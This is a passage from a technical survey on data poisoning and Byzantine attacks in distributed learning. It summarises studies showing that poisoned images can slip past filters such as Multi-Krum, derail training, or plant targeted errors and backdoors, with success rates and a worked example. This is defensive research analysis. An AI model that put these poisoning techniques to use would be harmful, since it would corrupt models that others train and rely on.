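The adversary in RAGD's theorem may choose any function that has a gradient. A real attacker who can only change data has fewer options. With one parameter and a convex loss, for example, the loss gradient on any dataset never decreases as the parameter increases. Poisoned data therefore can't push the model outwards with increasing force as it moves farther out, as a Byzantine node can.

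In some convex problems, restricting the attacker to poisoned data makes no difference to where training ends. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared model on a server. Their theorem assumes convex local losses, a constant step size and a learning method that recovers a user's preferred model if the user supplies enough data. Under these conditions, if an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending gradients that converge, the attacker can also bring it arbitrarily close to that target by supplying a fixed dataset.

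The proof only has to match the malicious gradients once they have settled, and the earlier gradients may be quite different. The settled gradients equal those of a user with a particular local model. Given enough data that fits this model, the ordinary protocol learns it.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested one attacker against ten honest users with 6,000 handwritten digits each. The attacker wanted a model that labels every digit as the next one up. Its gradient attack succeeded when the penalty grew with the squared distance between the local and shared models, but failed when the penalty grew with the distance itself, which limits each user's influence on the shared model. A version of the attack that used only poisoned data also succeeded under the squared penalty, with 2,000 poisoned samples to the honest users' 60,000.

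*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes that in personalised linear and logistic regression, securing training against poisoned data is as hard as securing the aggregation of gradients, so limits for gradient attacks also apply to data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the honest average is less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. The earlier four-hospital argument gave a similar limit but let the attacker choose arbitrary functions, while here the attacker only has to supply datasets.

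RAGD has no personal models, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But its final error also depends mainly on the gradients near the point where the models settle, so a poisoned dataset only has to produce the gradient the attacker wants there.

Deep networks are harder to analyse. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's parameters but not its outputs, so even unlimited data can't identify one preferred set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore cover only the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed.

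Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, ran experiments on whole networks, training image classifiers centrally on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knew the current model and could add new poisoned images at every iteration. These images had valid pixel values and were chosen so that their gradients resembled those of a known gradient attack.

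Poisoning 1% of each batch made training diverge in three of four runs with plain averaging and ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The attack keeps its gradients within the normal spread of the honest ones. Bouaziz and colleagues also used Multi-Krum, a filter that averages the vectors closest to their nearest neighbours, set to tolerate 10% bad vectors. The table shows how often poisoned images passed the filter in this attack and in a cruder one that tries to reverse the direction of training.

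| Share of poisoned images | Cruder attack | Attack within the honest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.02% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 20% | 91% | 87% |

Multi-Krum keeps almost 90% of all vectors at this setting, so the subtle poison passed about as often as honest data. At 5% contamination, the subtle poison drastically reduced accuracy, although a high pass rate didn't always mean the attack succeeded. The cruder poison passed only when its share exceeded the filter's setting. RWSE fails in the same way when the assumed $\varepsilon$ is too low.

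Poisoned images were still less effective than freely chosen gradients. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, gradient attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing, even at 1% contamination. Poisoned images from the subtle attack lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to 62.1% at 20% contamination, although training took 22 epochs instead of 4 to reach it. Stricter limits on the images weakened the attack.

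An attacker who must fix the dataset in advance is weaker than this one, but Bouaziz and colleagues leave open how much weaker. RAGD's proof allows poison that changes at every step, so its guarantee would cover both attackers if its other assumptions held. Those assumptions fail in this experiment because the networks are non-convex and the filter compares noisy gradients of single images.

### A difference that appears on new data

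Whether the poison is fixed can matter more for performance on new data than for the training loss. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) compare the two cases for training with a server in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They measure uniform stability, the largest expected change in the loss on any sample when one honest training sample is replaced. A stable algorithm can't perform much worse on new data than on its training data.

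Suppose the losses are convex and the filter keeps the $n-f$ gradients with the smallest spread in any direction. Then $f$ poisoned workers among $n$ add a term of order $f/(n-f)$ to the instability, while $f$ Byzantine workers add a term of at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ if they make up a third or more of the workers. For nine bad workers out of twenty, these expressions are about 0.8 and 2.1, up to constant factors. When fewer than a third are Byzantine, Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound of order $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$ but no matching lower bound, so the theory doesn't establish a gap between the two kinds of attack.

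The hard example for Byzantine workers relies on two abilities that a dataset fixed before training lacks. The Byzantine workers send gradients larger than any valid sample could produce, which makes the filter discard half of the honest workers. They also watch the honest messages and change their behaviour completely if a single honest sample has changed.

This is compatible with the equivalence of Farhadkhani and colleagues, because their attacker builds its dataset for one particular collection of honest data, whereas stability concerns what happens when that collection changes slightly. Nobody has proved a corresponding stability result for RWSE or for RAGD's network without a server. Until someone does, the lower figure for data poisoning is only a reason to expect that RAGD's restriction to poisoned nodes also helps on new data.

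### Good accuracy with chosen errors

A model close to the right parameters can still make the mistake an attacker wants. In logistic regression, the score for an input $a$ is its inner product with the parameter vector, so a parameter error of length $R$ can shift the score by as much as $R\|a\|$. An image with 100 fully bright pixels has length 10, so the PL radius of 0.70 from the earlier worked example allows a shift of 7, enough to raise a predicted probability from 1% to 92%.

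The shift reaches this size only for inputs that line up with the parameter error. It may be close to zero for most images, so a test on ordinary images wouldn't reveal the problem. RAGD's bound limits only the length of the parameter error, whereas an attacker with a specific target cares about its direction.

RWSE can let such an error through because it measures only the total distance between vectors. Suppose the five gradients have a second coordinate for a pixel that is blank in every honest image, so the honest values there are all 0. The poisoned node sends its original 0.5 in the first coordinate and 0.8 in the second. Its distance from every honest gradient is below 1, while the honest gradients at 0 and 1.0 are exactly 1 apart. The filter therefore drops the honest gradient at 1.0, just as it does on clean data, and returns 0.2 in the second coordinate, compared with 0.16 for the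 plain mean.

If this push continues at every step and a regularising term gives that coordinate a curvature of 0.1, the parameter settles 2 units from its correct value. Ordinary images don't use this parameter, but lighting up its pixel multiplies or divides the predicted odds by about 7, depending on the direction of the push. With real poisoned images, the effect would be smaller, because the push weakens as the model learns to fit them. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end would remove this poison, because the poisoned value is the only nonzero value in its coordinate.

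Targeted attacks also work on large networks. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) altered a small fraction of ImageNet's training images in ways people could hardly see, and networks trained from scratch on the full dataset then misclassified a chosen, unmodified test image. The training was centralised and the altered images weren't confined to particular nodes, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work against RAGD.

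In a decentralised network, such attacks sometimes weaken with distance from their source. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's example of a ring network, a backdoor survives for only a few links. RAGD would remove most of this protection, because its averaging rounds spread whatever passes the filters almost evenly across the network before the next step.
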